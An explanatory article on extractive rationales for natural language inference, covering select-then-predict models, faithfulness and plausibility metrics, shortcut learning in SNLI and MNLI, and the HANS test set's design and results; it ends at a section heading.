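# Extractive rationales in natural language inference: why they are attractive and how robust they are

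## What extractive rationales are and why people want them

In natural language inference (NLI), a system takes a premise, which is assumed to be true, and a hypothesis, and labels the relationship between them. The correct label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely not true, and neutral if it might be true. Older papers call this task recognising textual entailment. Other problems can be reduced to NLI. For instance, checking a summary against its source largely means checking whether the source entails each sentence of the summary.

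Much of the research uses one dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced and which holds about 570,000 labelled pairs. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a photo caption and wrote three new sentences for it, one per label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reprints an example from the workers' instructions, with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". The table adds the words that a reader might point to in defence of each label.

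| Hypothesis | Label | Words in the premise | Words in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | dogs, field | animals, outdoors |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | running | sitting |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | none | to catch a stick |

An extractive rationale is a set of words copied from the input and offered as the justification for a prediction. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) set two conditions that later work mostly kept. The selection must be short and coherent enough to read, and it must be enough on its own to produce nearly the same prediction as the full text. The paper's motivation was that people in fields such as medicine, where a prediction can decide a treatment, need to see what the prediction is based on.

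### How a model produces a rationale

One way to get a rationale is to score the words after the model has made its prediction, without changing the model. A full-input model, which is an ordinary classifier that reads the whole input, returns a label. A scoring method then gives each word a number for its importance to that label, and the top few words become the rationale. Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if a word's numerical representation changed slightly. LIME, another popular method, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results. Other methods base the scores on attention weights, which the network uses to mix information between word positions.

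Scoring words after the fact doesn't reduce accuracy, because the classifier is unchanged. But BERT and similar encoders (networks that turn text into vectors for labelling, rather than generating text) combine information from all positions. By the upper layers, the vector at "dogs" may also carry information about "field" and "outdoors", so its score may not reflect "dogs" alone. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, therefore call it misleading to highlight the original words using such scores and present the result as an explanation.

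A select-then-predict model builds the rationale into the decision. In the notation of Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, a first component R reads the input x and outputs a mask, z = R(x), with a 1 for each word to keep and a 0 for each word to drop. A second component C predicts from what is left:

ŷ = C(z ⊙ x)

The symbol ⊙ means position-by-position multiplication, which removes the words whose mask value is 0. For the entailment pair above, the mask for the eleven words of premise and hypothesis would be (0,1,0,0,0,0,1,0,0,1,1), and C would receive only "dogs", "field", "animals" and "outdoors".

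Training such a pair of components is awkward, because usually nobody has marked the right words and because a hard choice between 0 and 1 blocks the gradients that neural networks learn from. Lei and colleagues trained both parts together to minimise

‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_(t−1)|

The first term is the prediction error of the second component, called the encoder, which uses only the selected words. The second term penalises every word selected, and the third penalises every switch between selecting and skipping, which favours phrases over scattered words. The mask above selects four words and switches five times, so it adds 4λ₁ + 5λ₂ to the prediction error. Trying every mask is infeasible, so the method samples a few and averages over them. It worked well on beer reviews. When the model predicted the rating for appearance, 96.3% of the words it selected were in sentences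 about appearance, compared with 80.6% for an attention baseline that selected about as much text.

Sampling makes training erratic, though, so Jain and colleagues proposed a simpler recipe called FRESH. They train an ordinary classifier, score its input words by any method, and turn the scores into a hard selection. Then they train a second classifier that receives only the selected snippets as input. The scores need not accurately explain the first classifier, because the second one makes the decision, using only the snippet.

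A third design has no second component. Popovič and Färber (2025), in *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, train a token classifier to label each word of the premise as supporting the hypothesis, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A fixed rule that anyone can apply by hand then gives the answer: contradiction if any word has the contradicting label, entailment if there are supporting words and no contradicting ones, and neutral otherwise. However, the encoder processes both sentences in full before it labels any word, so readers can trace the answer to the labels but still can't see why "running" got its label.

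### The words people marked in SNLI

To train or grade such systems, researchers need to know which words people would pick. The main source for NLI is e-SNLI, which Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected from 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, highlighted the words that seemed essential for that label, and then wrote a one-sentence explanation using at least half of them. Training pairs got one annotation and test pairs got three. The instructions directed workers to focus on the non-obvious elements rather than the parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats.

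Workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise for entailment pairs, and at least one in each sentence for contradiction pairs. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues wanted to stress that a neutral hypothesis adds something the premise lacks, and to stop workers from mixing up the two sentences.

This guidance is sensible for annotators but causes a problem for models. Annotators who follow it mark words in the premise if and only if the pair is not neutral, so the position of the marks reveals whether the label is neutral, regardless of which words are marked. A selector that learned to reproduce the human marks exactly would first have to decide whether the pair is neutral, and the predictor could then infer that decision from the position of the marks alone.

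Annotators who follow the same rules agree fairly well on which words to mark. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) compared individual annotators with the majority on 9,807 e-SNLI items and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and how to measure them

Rationales can be judged on two largely independent qualities. Plausibility is how far a rationale agrees with what people would mark or find convincing, and faithfulness is how far it reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a judge who consults a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, worse than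 no explanation. They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, since a person who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Because any readable account of a large network loses some information, they want researchers to report degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, e-SNLI among them, and its measures became the usual ones. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted label on the full input, r for the rationale, and x \ r for the input with the rationale removed. Then

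sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 0.90 on the dogs example. The probability falls to 0.85 when the input contains only "dogs", "field", "animals" and "outdoors". Sufficiency is the size of that drop, 0.05, and despite the name, a low score is better because it means little was lost by removing the other words. If those four words are removed instead, the probability falls to 0.40. Comprehensiveness is the size of this drop, 0.50, and a high score is better because it suggests that the removed words mattered.

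For agreement with people the measure is intersection over union (IOU), the number of words that both the model and the annotator marked, divided by the number that either marked:

IOU = |z ∩ z*| / |z ∪ z*|

where z* is the human selection. If the annotator marked the four words above and the model marked "dogs", "running", "animals" and "outdoors", they share three words out of five, and the IOU is 0.6. DeYoung and colleagues count an overlap above 0.5 as a match and compute an F1 score (a combined measure of how many of the model's rationales match and how many of the human ones it finds) from the matches.

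Their baselines show how much these qualities can diverge. They used several methods to explain one BERT-based classifier, which scored 0.96 on e-SNLI. The table's agreement column uses a score that rewards ranking the human-marked words highest. The other two columns are averages over several cut-offs, from the top 1% to the top 50% of words.

| Source of the word scores | Agreement with human marks | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
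|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random scores | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

Attention does barely better than random scores on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency. All the sufficiency figures are poor, probably in part because SNLI sentences are so short that the smaller cut-offs keep only a word or two.

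For select-then-predict models, DeYoung and colleagues report only how well the rationales agree with people's, because such models are faithful by design. A model of the kind Lei and colleagues proposed reached an F1 of 0.917 on the e-SNLI labels when it was trained on the human marks and 0.903 when it was not. The rationales changed far more, with an IOU-based agreement score of 0.693 with the marks and 0.261 without. So the model could do the task nearly as well from words that people would not have chosen. Both versions also fell short of the full-input classifier's 0.96. This fits with *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023), which notes that select-then-predict models tend to lose accuracy because they predict from only part of the input. *REFER* adds that the design ensures sufficiency but not comprehensiveness, so the words left out might have supported the same answer just as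 well.

These scores also need care because both faithfulness measures test the model on text with words removed, which is unlike the text it was trained on. A system can learn to recognise such text and behave differently on it, and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this. On a set of medical trial reports, an added procedure raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales from 0.13 to 0.61 while the model's task score stayed at 58.2. For rationales made of randomly chosen words, comprehensiveness rose from 0.05 to 0.65. A high score is therefore poor evidence if a developer has trained for it, though it can still be informative otherwise.

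### The case for rationales

The simplest argument for extractive rationales is that they let a reader check the answer against the text. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) explains what this makes possible. Someone who disputes a decision, say in a legal setting, can object that the model did not use a relevant phrase, or that the phrase it selected does not support the outcome. A reader with no view of the right answer can still lower their trust when the highlighted words are commas and articles.

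Extractive rationales help developers find which part of a model caused an error, which the label alone doesn't show. Suppose a select-then-predict model wrongly labels the couch sentence neutral. If it selected only "couch", the selector missed the relevant words and needs fixing. If it selected "running" and "sitting", the selector found the right evidence, and the predictor needs fixing.

Copying also ensures that a rationale's words are in the text and shows the reader where to find them. A language model that writes out the facts behind its answer may include one that the premise does not contain, and the reader has to search the whole premise to check because generated sentences do not point to a place in it. Popovič and Färber give this as a main reason for preferring extraction. However, a copied selection can still mislead by what it omits. One SNLI hypothesis states that a woman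 is not taking money for her sticks. If a selector drops "not", the remaining words all come from the text but suggest the opposite.

The benefit grows with the length of the premise. In ERASER, the average e-SNLI text is 16 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), short enough that readers can find the evidence without help. The average medical trial report in the same benchmark has 4,761 tokens, so a highlighted sentence saves the reader work. Jain and colleagues suggest giving human classifiers the extracted snippets instead of the full documents. Yet most experiments on rationales in NLI use short SNLI-style pairs, where rationales have the least practical benefit.

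Extractive rationales can also take less compute to produce. Picking out words does not require a model that can generate text, so a small encoder can do it in a single pass over the input. Popovič and Färber note that such encoders are usually much lighter than generative models and are still used for many language tasks because they are efficient.

The last argument is that extractive rationales could improve the answers themselves, as well as documenting them better. A model that has to select its evidence before it decides might learn to leave out irrelevant or misleading text, so the predictor would never see it. Chen and colleagues describe selection as a possible way to protect the predictor, though at the outset this was only a hope.

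### What no span contains

Extractive rationales suit some tasks better than others. In a beer review, the phrase praising the colour is more or less the reason for a high appearance score. In NLI, the reason is usually a relation between words or a piece of background knowledge, which can't be extracted because it doesn't appear in the input.

When Camburu and colleagues introduced e-SNLI, they argued that extracted words don't show how a model relates them. If a model extracts "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors", the reader cannot tell whether it has learned that a woman is a person or, wrongly, that a person is a woman. The direction matters because one order gives entailment and the other does not. The reader also cannot tell whether the model paired "woman" with "person" and "mountain" with "outdoors". Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between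 Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, go further and argue that extractive rationales "necessarily fall short" on reasoning tasks like this. In one of their examples, the premise describes a child laughing in a swing with a woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The pair is neutral because the child may not be the woman's daughter and the woman may not be a mother. Highlighting "mother" and "daughter" shows which words make the pair neutral, but not why. Their solution is a model that writes an explanation instead of selecting words.

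This seems right as a claim about completeness, and it is hard to see how better selection could answer it. But a rationale can be useful without being a complete argument. A competent reader who sees "mother" and "daughter" highlighted will supply the missing step at once. In a text of several pages, though, the reader could not easily tell where to look without the highlights. A written explanation states the relation but does not guarantee that the model relied on it. Jacovi and Goldberg use text generated after the fact as their standard example of an explanation that is plausible but has no guarantee of being faithful.

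The objection is more serious when the purpose is to find out how the model works. The reader supplies the step "a woman is a person", and will do so just as readily when the model made no such inference.

### Shortcuts, and what selection might do about them

There is good reason to think that models often rely on shortcuts instead of valid reasons. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In NLI, a shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being a valid reason for it.

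The clearest demonstration comes from removing the premise. Without it there is no inference to make, so a model should do no better than guessing, or about 33% on three balanced labels. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained a small encoder, ELECTRA-Small, on SNLI. It scored 89.4% when trained on both sentences and 61.6% when trained on the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues had already reached 67% from the hypothesis alone in 2018, with a classifier that only counts words and word pairs.

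The clues come from how the crowd workers wrote. A quick way to contradict a caption is to deny it. In the SNLI training data, the phrase "nobody is" occurs in 1,784 contradictions and, by Román Jaimes's count, never with another label. A quick way to write an entailed sentence is to make the caption vaguer, for example by changing "dog" to "animal" or "beach" to "outdoors". For a neutral sentence, workers added a purpose or a cause. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the dogs example in the instructions encouraged some of these habits, since it contains "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick". Replacing the workers with a language model does not remove the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4.

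These numbers measure how much the hypothesis alone reveals about the label. They do not prove that a model given both sentences relies on the same clues, but other results suggest that it often does. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into items their hypothesis-only classifier got right and items it got wrong. The best full-input model they tried, trained in the ordinary way, scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second.

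A shortcut does no visible harm as long as the test data have the same quirks as the training data. It fails under distribution shift, when the two differ. Román Jaimes created a small shift by having a language model minimally edit the premise so that the correct label changed, while the hypothesis and its clue stayed the same. The ordinary model got both the original and the edited version right in 63.5% of cases. If its errors had been independent and occurred at its usual rate, the figure would have been about 80%. Word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis is another clue. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others, so a model can gain accuracy by treating shared words as a sign of entailment. HANS is a test set built to defeat such word-overlap shortcuts.

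Selecting evidence might help here. Requiring a model to justify "contradiction" with words from both sentences puts some pressure on it to compare them, and if it selects only "nobody", a reader will notice. But the words that give away the label are often good evidence too. In the dogs example, a careful annotator would mark "animals" and "outdoors", which are also among the words that can identify an entailed hypothesis without the premise. A highlight on them looks the same whether the model compared the sentences or relied on the hypothesis alone.

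Jacovi and Goldberg describe worse ways that select-then-predict models could fail. Because the selector reads the whole input, it can make the decision itself and signal it to the predictor through which words it selects, for instance by choosing words near the start for one label and near the end for another. They tested whether the masks carry such information by training a separate classifier to predict a model's decision from the pattern of ones and zeros alone. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, the classifier was correct 69.1% of the time for the model of Lei and colleagues and 54.2% for FRESH. On the medical trial reports, the masks from the model of Lei and colleagues revealed almost nothing about its decisions. None of these tasks was NLI, and the test doesn't show that the predictor uses the information in the mask. However, the e-SNLI rule for neutral pairs causes the human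 marks to reveal the label in the same way.

A selector can also base its decision on one span and pass a different one to the predictor. In NLI, it might infer contradiction from "nobody is" and then select a plausible-looking pair of words elsewhere in the two sentences that leads the predictor to the same label. This rationale would pass the usual test of faithfulness, since the predictor received nothing else, but the reader would have no sign of the shortcut. It is therefore an open question whether making a model select its evidence prevents shortcuts or hides them.

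## HANS, a test set built to defeat word-overlap shortcuts

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a shortcut by giving it sentences where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) for this purpose. In each of its 30,000 sentence pairs, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs, so word overlap doesn't predict the label.

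Models tested on HANS have usually been trained on MNLI (also called MultiNLI), the successor to SNLI. Crowd workers wrote MNLI's hypotheses by the same procedure as SNLI's, but its premises come from several genres instead of photo captions. Its training set has 392,702 pairs.

### Three heuristics that usually work

HANS targets three heuristics, which are simple rules that a model could pick up from its training data. The last two columns of the table show how many MNLI training pairs each rule gets right and how many it gets wrong.

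| Heuristic | Rule | A pair on which it fails | Right in MNLI | Wrong in MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

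The rules are nested, so a hypothesis that fits the narrowest rule also fits the other two. "The artist slept" is a complete clause of its premise, so it is also an unbroken run of words, and all its words overlap. "The actor danced" is an unbroken run but not a grammatical unit, because "the actor" belongs with "near". "The doctor paid the actor" has only the word overlap, because it skips "was" and "by". The counts are nested too, so the 2,158 pairs include the 1,274, which include the 1,004.

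Where the lexical overlap rule applies in MNLI, it is right 89% of the time, and the two narrower rules are right about 95% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions to the lexical overlap rule, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first, so the exceptions are weaker evidence against the rule than their number suggests.

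Partial overlap also predicts the label in MNLI, which matters because pairs with complete overlap make up only about 0.6% of the dataset and seem too few to teach a model much. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, measured the words that two sentences share as a fraction of all the words in either. The average was 0.33 for entailed pairs and 0.22 for the others.

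### Thirty templates

McCoy and colleagues generated the sentences from templates. One template for the subsequence heuristic pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each heuristic has five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs per template and so 10,000 per heuristic. The pairs for a broad heuristic exclude those that a narrower one covers, so the hypothesis in a lexical overlap pair is never an unbroken run of words from its premise.

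HANS has two controls to rule out other reasons for a right or wrong answer. If the set contained "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis just because books don't read. The core vocabulary therefore contains only nouns that are plausible as subjects of every verb and as objects of every transitive verb. The second control applies to verbs that can take either a noun or a clause. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could get this wrong because "believed" took only noun objects in its training data. So the set uses only verbs that appear at least 50 times in each relevant construction in the MNLI training data.

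HANS merges MNLI's contradiction and neutral labels into a single non-entailment label because the two are hard to tell apart in its sentences. For example, the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could both be true, so the pair is neutral. But the premise suggests that the actor did not help, so many annotators would call the pair a contradiction. To score a three-label model, a tester takes its most probable label and counts either contradiction or neutral as non-entailment.

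### The results in 2019

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI: Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads the words in sequence; SPINN, which receives a parse tree (a diagram of the sentence's grammar); and BERT. The entailment and overall columns in the table are averages over equal-sized parts of HANS.

| Model | MNLI test set | HANS entailment | Non-entailment: lexical overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent | HANS overall |
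|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 2% | 6% | 11% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 16% | 4% | 16% | 55% |

Nine of the twelve non-entailment scores are below 10%, while random guessing would score 50%. The models labeled nearly every example "entailment", as they would if they had learned the heuristics.

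BERT's few successes were spread unevenly across types of sentence pair. On pairs with a conjunction, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", its accuracy was 39%. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", it was 0%. BERT recognised about half the time that a sentence such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" does not entail "The doctor resigned", but it never recognised that the sentence also does not entail "The lawyer danced".

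BERT probably encoded enough grammar to do better on HANS. Earlier work had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed most of BERT's poor performance to MNLI, which does little to train a model to use grammar when classifying entailment.

Their next experiment supports this. They added 30,000 new pairs from the same thirty templates to the training data, an increase of about 8%, and retrained the models. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy hardly changed (84.4%, up from 84.1%). Decomposable Attention still scored only 26% on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, because its architecture does not represent word order.

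A model could reach 100% by memorising the templates, so McCoy et al. also retrained the models with six of the thirty kinds of pair left out each time, and tested them on those six. Some of the learning carried over, and BERT got every subject-object swap right without having trained on any. But when the added data contained non-entailed passive sentences and no entailed ones, BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. It had probably learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment. On a separate set of sentences comparing two things, such as a cat and a dog, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

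A high HANS score is therefore informative only if the model has not trained on HANS-like sentences.

### How to read a HANS score

Most papers report one overall accuracy. Because the labels are balanced, it is the mean of two accuracies:

overall = (accuracy on entailment + accuracy on non-entailment) / 2

A model that always answers "entailment" gets 100% on the entailment examples and 0% on the non-entailment examples, or 50% overall. Flipping a coin gets 50% on each, and choosing at random among the three MNLI labels gets 33% and 67%, because two of the three labels count as non-entailment. Both also average 50%, so a model that follows the heuristics perfectly gets the same overall score as one that ignores the sentences.

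The same problem affects higher scores. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested RoBERTa-large, a larger encoder than the BERT of 2019. It got 99.9% of entailment pairs and 56.2% of non-entailment pairs right. Its overall score was 78%, but it did little better than chance on the non-entailment pairs, where the heuristics fail.

A model that followed the heuristics would get every entailment pair right, so it would score at least 50%. A score far below 50% therefore means that the model also fails on pairs where word overlap gives the right answer.

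Some researchers avoid the averaging problem by measuring accuracy only on non-entailment pairs, as *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) does. That works for a model known to do well on entailment, but a model that always answers "non-entailment" would also get a perfect score. Reporting accuracy on both entailment and non-entailment pairs is safest.

### The same model, trained 100 times

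The 2019 results came from a single training run of BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) repeated the training on MNLI 100 times. The runs all started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top.

The 100 models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs. They also all did well on the entailment examples in HANS, but their accuracies on the non-entailment examples varied widely.

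| Non-entailment pairs | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all five templates | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Lexical overlap, subject-object swaps only | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Subsequence, all five templates | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent, all five templates | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The original paper's striking 0% on subject-object swaps was therefore partly bad luck, since another run of the same code could have given 66%. But no run did well on the subsequence or constituent pairs, so the general finding still holds.

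The differences between runs seem to reflect different strategies, not just noise. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* blends the parameters of two trained models in varying proportions and checks whether the blends still work. If they do, the two models lie in the same region of good solutions. According to the summary in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), sorting the 100 BERTs by this test gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by accuracy on lexical overlap. Models in one group make some use of grammar, while those in the other treat a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words.

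The design of HANS makes the variation look larger. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain why. Let C_i be 1 if a model gets pair i right and 0 if it does not. Over repeated training runs, the variance of the accuracy on N pairs is

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(C_i) + (2/N²) Σ_(i<j) Cov(C_i, C_j)

The first sum, from pairs whose answers change independently, becomes negligible in a large test set. The second comes from pairs whose answers change together, and HANS has many of these because a model that learns to handle one sentence from a template usually handles the other 999 as well. Over ten runs of BERT-base, the standard deviation of the HANS score was 1.51 percentage points. If the answers had varied independently, it would have been 0.10. HANS scores are therefore much less stable than you would expect from a test set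 of 30,000 pairs, and Zhou and colleagues advise researchers to report several runs.

Details of the training code matter even more than the random seed. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, found published scores for BERT-base ranging from 50.0% to 62.5%. They trained the same architecture with two programs and got averages of 54% with a widely used one and 69% with their own. The spread persists, with Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) reporting 52.4% for BERT-base over three runs in *UNMASK*. If a paper compares a new method's score of 65% with a BERT baseline from another paper, the gain could come entirely from the training program.

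### Later encoders score far higher

Larger encoders, and encoders pretrained on more text, do much better on HANS without any HANS-like training data. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained on about ten times as much text. The table compares results from Zhou and colleagues, from both of Bhargava and colleagues' programs, and from *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020). All scores are overall accuracies, averaged over several runs.

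| Encoder | Tu and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Bhargava and colleagues, common program | Bhargava and colleagues, own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.5% | 62.3% | 54.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-large | 71.4% | 72.4% | 72.0% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.1% | 72.5% | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.1% | 75.9% | 80.0% | 82.1% |

Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 result for RoBERTa-base, 74.5%, is in the same range. Increasing model size helps only past a certain point. Bhargava and colleagues also trained four versions of BERT smaller than BERT-base, and all four scored between 50% and 52.3%.

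Tu and colleagues traced the improvement to the few MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs in which every hypothesis word appears in the premise, while the original paper reported 261. They then removed non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those with the highest overlap. After they removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a comparable drop. Pretraining therefore helps a model learn more from a small number of exceptions, but the model can still adopt the shortcut.

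Learning from these exceptions also takes more training. BERT-base reached its full accuracy on MNLI after about three passes through the training data, but its HANS score kept rising until about the tenth. Developers normally stop training when the MNLI score levels off, so they would miss the later gains on HANS.

This suggests training models more on the exceptions, and Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues did so without using any knowledge of HANS. They first trained a weak model that ignores word order and recorded which MNLI pairs it never learned, or learned and then forgot. Then they took a fully trained BERT and trained it further on only those 63,390 pairs. Its HANS score rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, while its MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. Further training on the same number of random pairs raised the HANS score only to 63.6%.

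### Does a low score prove a shortcut?

Researchers commonly treat a low HANS score as a sign that a model uses the heuristics. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) still describes poor performance this way. The original HANS paper described the models' behavior slightly more cautiously, as consistent with the heuristics.

Joshi and colleagues argue that a low score can have another cause. Some clues are irrelevant to the correct label, such as the director's name in a film review, and it is easy to test whether a model relies on them by changing the name and checking whether the prediction changes. Word overlap, however, does matter for entailment. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "doctor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis removes the entailment. In their terms, overlap has a high probability of necessity (changing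 it would probably change the label) and a low probability of sufficiency (adding it would often not produce the label).

A test of whether a model treats word overlap as sufficient for entailment must keep the overlap and change the label, which requires changing something else in the sentences. HANS changes the grammar. Many of its non-entailment pairs depend on passives or on adverbs such as "probably", and Joshi and colleagues describe these constructions as rare in MNLI. A model might therefore fail on these pairs because it relies on overlap or because it has not learned what the constructions imply.

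RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on HANS and 93.6% on non-entailed MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words appear in the premise. The gap was larger for BERT-base, which scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on the MNLI pairs. If these models answered "entailment" whenever overlap was high, they would have failed on both sets.

This shows that a low score on HANS does not mean the model has learned only the heuristic. But the MNLI pairs are probably too easy to show how little the models depend on overlap. A hypothesis can pass the 80% threshold and still contain a word that is not in the premise and gives the label away, such as "not". About half of the MNLI training pairs that contradict the overlap rule have a negation only in the premise, so a model could get many similar test pairs right by using negation as a shortcut.

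Unfamiliar grammar also doesn't explain why the errors are so one-sided. In Joshi and colleagues' test, BERT-base got 87% of the non-entailment pairs wrong and less than 1% of the entailment pairs. People find HANS difficult too, but they make both kinds of error. Crowd workers in the original study averaged 76% accuracy, against 92% for crowd workers on MNLI in an earlier study. Their accuracy on HANS was about the same for entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%. The grammar isn't always unusual, either. Subject-object swaps require only knowing who did what to whom in a short active sentence, and BERT-base averaged 19% accuracy on them.

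Overlap is the obvious explanation for why these models lean towards "entailment" when they are unsure, but it may not be the only one. Bhargava and colleagues took MNLI training pairs on which BERT and RoBERTa had low confidence and inserted, deleted or changed characters in 30% of the content words. This reduced the overlap, so models relying on it should have answered "entailment" less often. Instead, accuracy on entailed pairs rose by 12 to 36 points and accuracy on contradictions fell by 8 to 29. The models may still have reacted to the remaining overlap, as Bhargava and colleagues suggest, or they may tend to answer "entailment" whenever they can't interpret a sentence. HANS can't be used to test which explanation is right, because it has no pairs with the same grammar and low overlap.

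Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model rewrite MNLI pairs to remove a suspected clue while keeping the relationship between the sentences the same. If the trained classifier's probability for the label associated with the clue then drops, the classifier was probably using the clue. Three of the ten clues they tested were forms of word overlap, and removing each one lowered the probability for both BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. RoBERTa-base was therefore still sensitive to overlap although it scored 74.5% on HANS, so a fairly high score does not rule out the shortcut. But Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that a rewrite can't change one property of a sentence and hold all the others fixed. A pair with less overlap may also be harder to judge, and that alone could lower the probability of entailment.

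## Whether highlighted words can reveal a word-overlap shortcut

Word overlap is a relation between two sentences, while a highlight marks individual words. A pair of examples from McCoy and colleagues' paper on HANS shows the difficulty. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. The two premises contain the same words and the hypothesis doesn't change, so any words a model could highlight in one case are also present in the other.

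Suppose a model answers "entailment" for the first pair and highlights "judge", "paid" and "actor" in both sentences. A model that understood the passive would need those words, but so would one that only checked whether the hypothesis words occur in the premise. Also highlighting "was" and "by" would do little to tell the two models apart, because both premises contain those words. The premises differ only in which noun comes after "by", and a set of highlighted words does not record word order.

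McCoy and colleagues found this failure in a BERT model in 2019. The model got 100% of the entailed passives right and 0% of the non-entailed ones. Someone who saw only its correct answers, with sensible words highlighted, would have had no reason to suspect the failure.

### A highlight for a reader and a mask for a predictor

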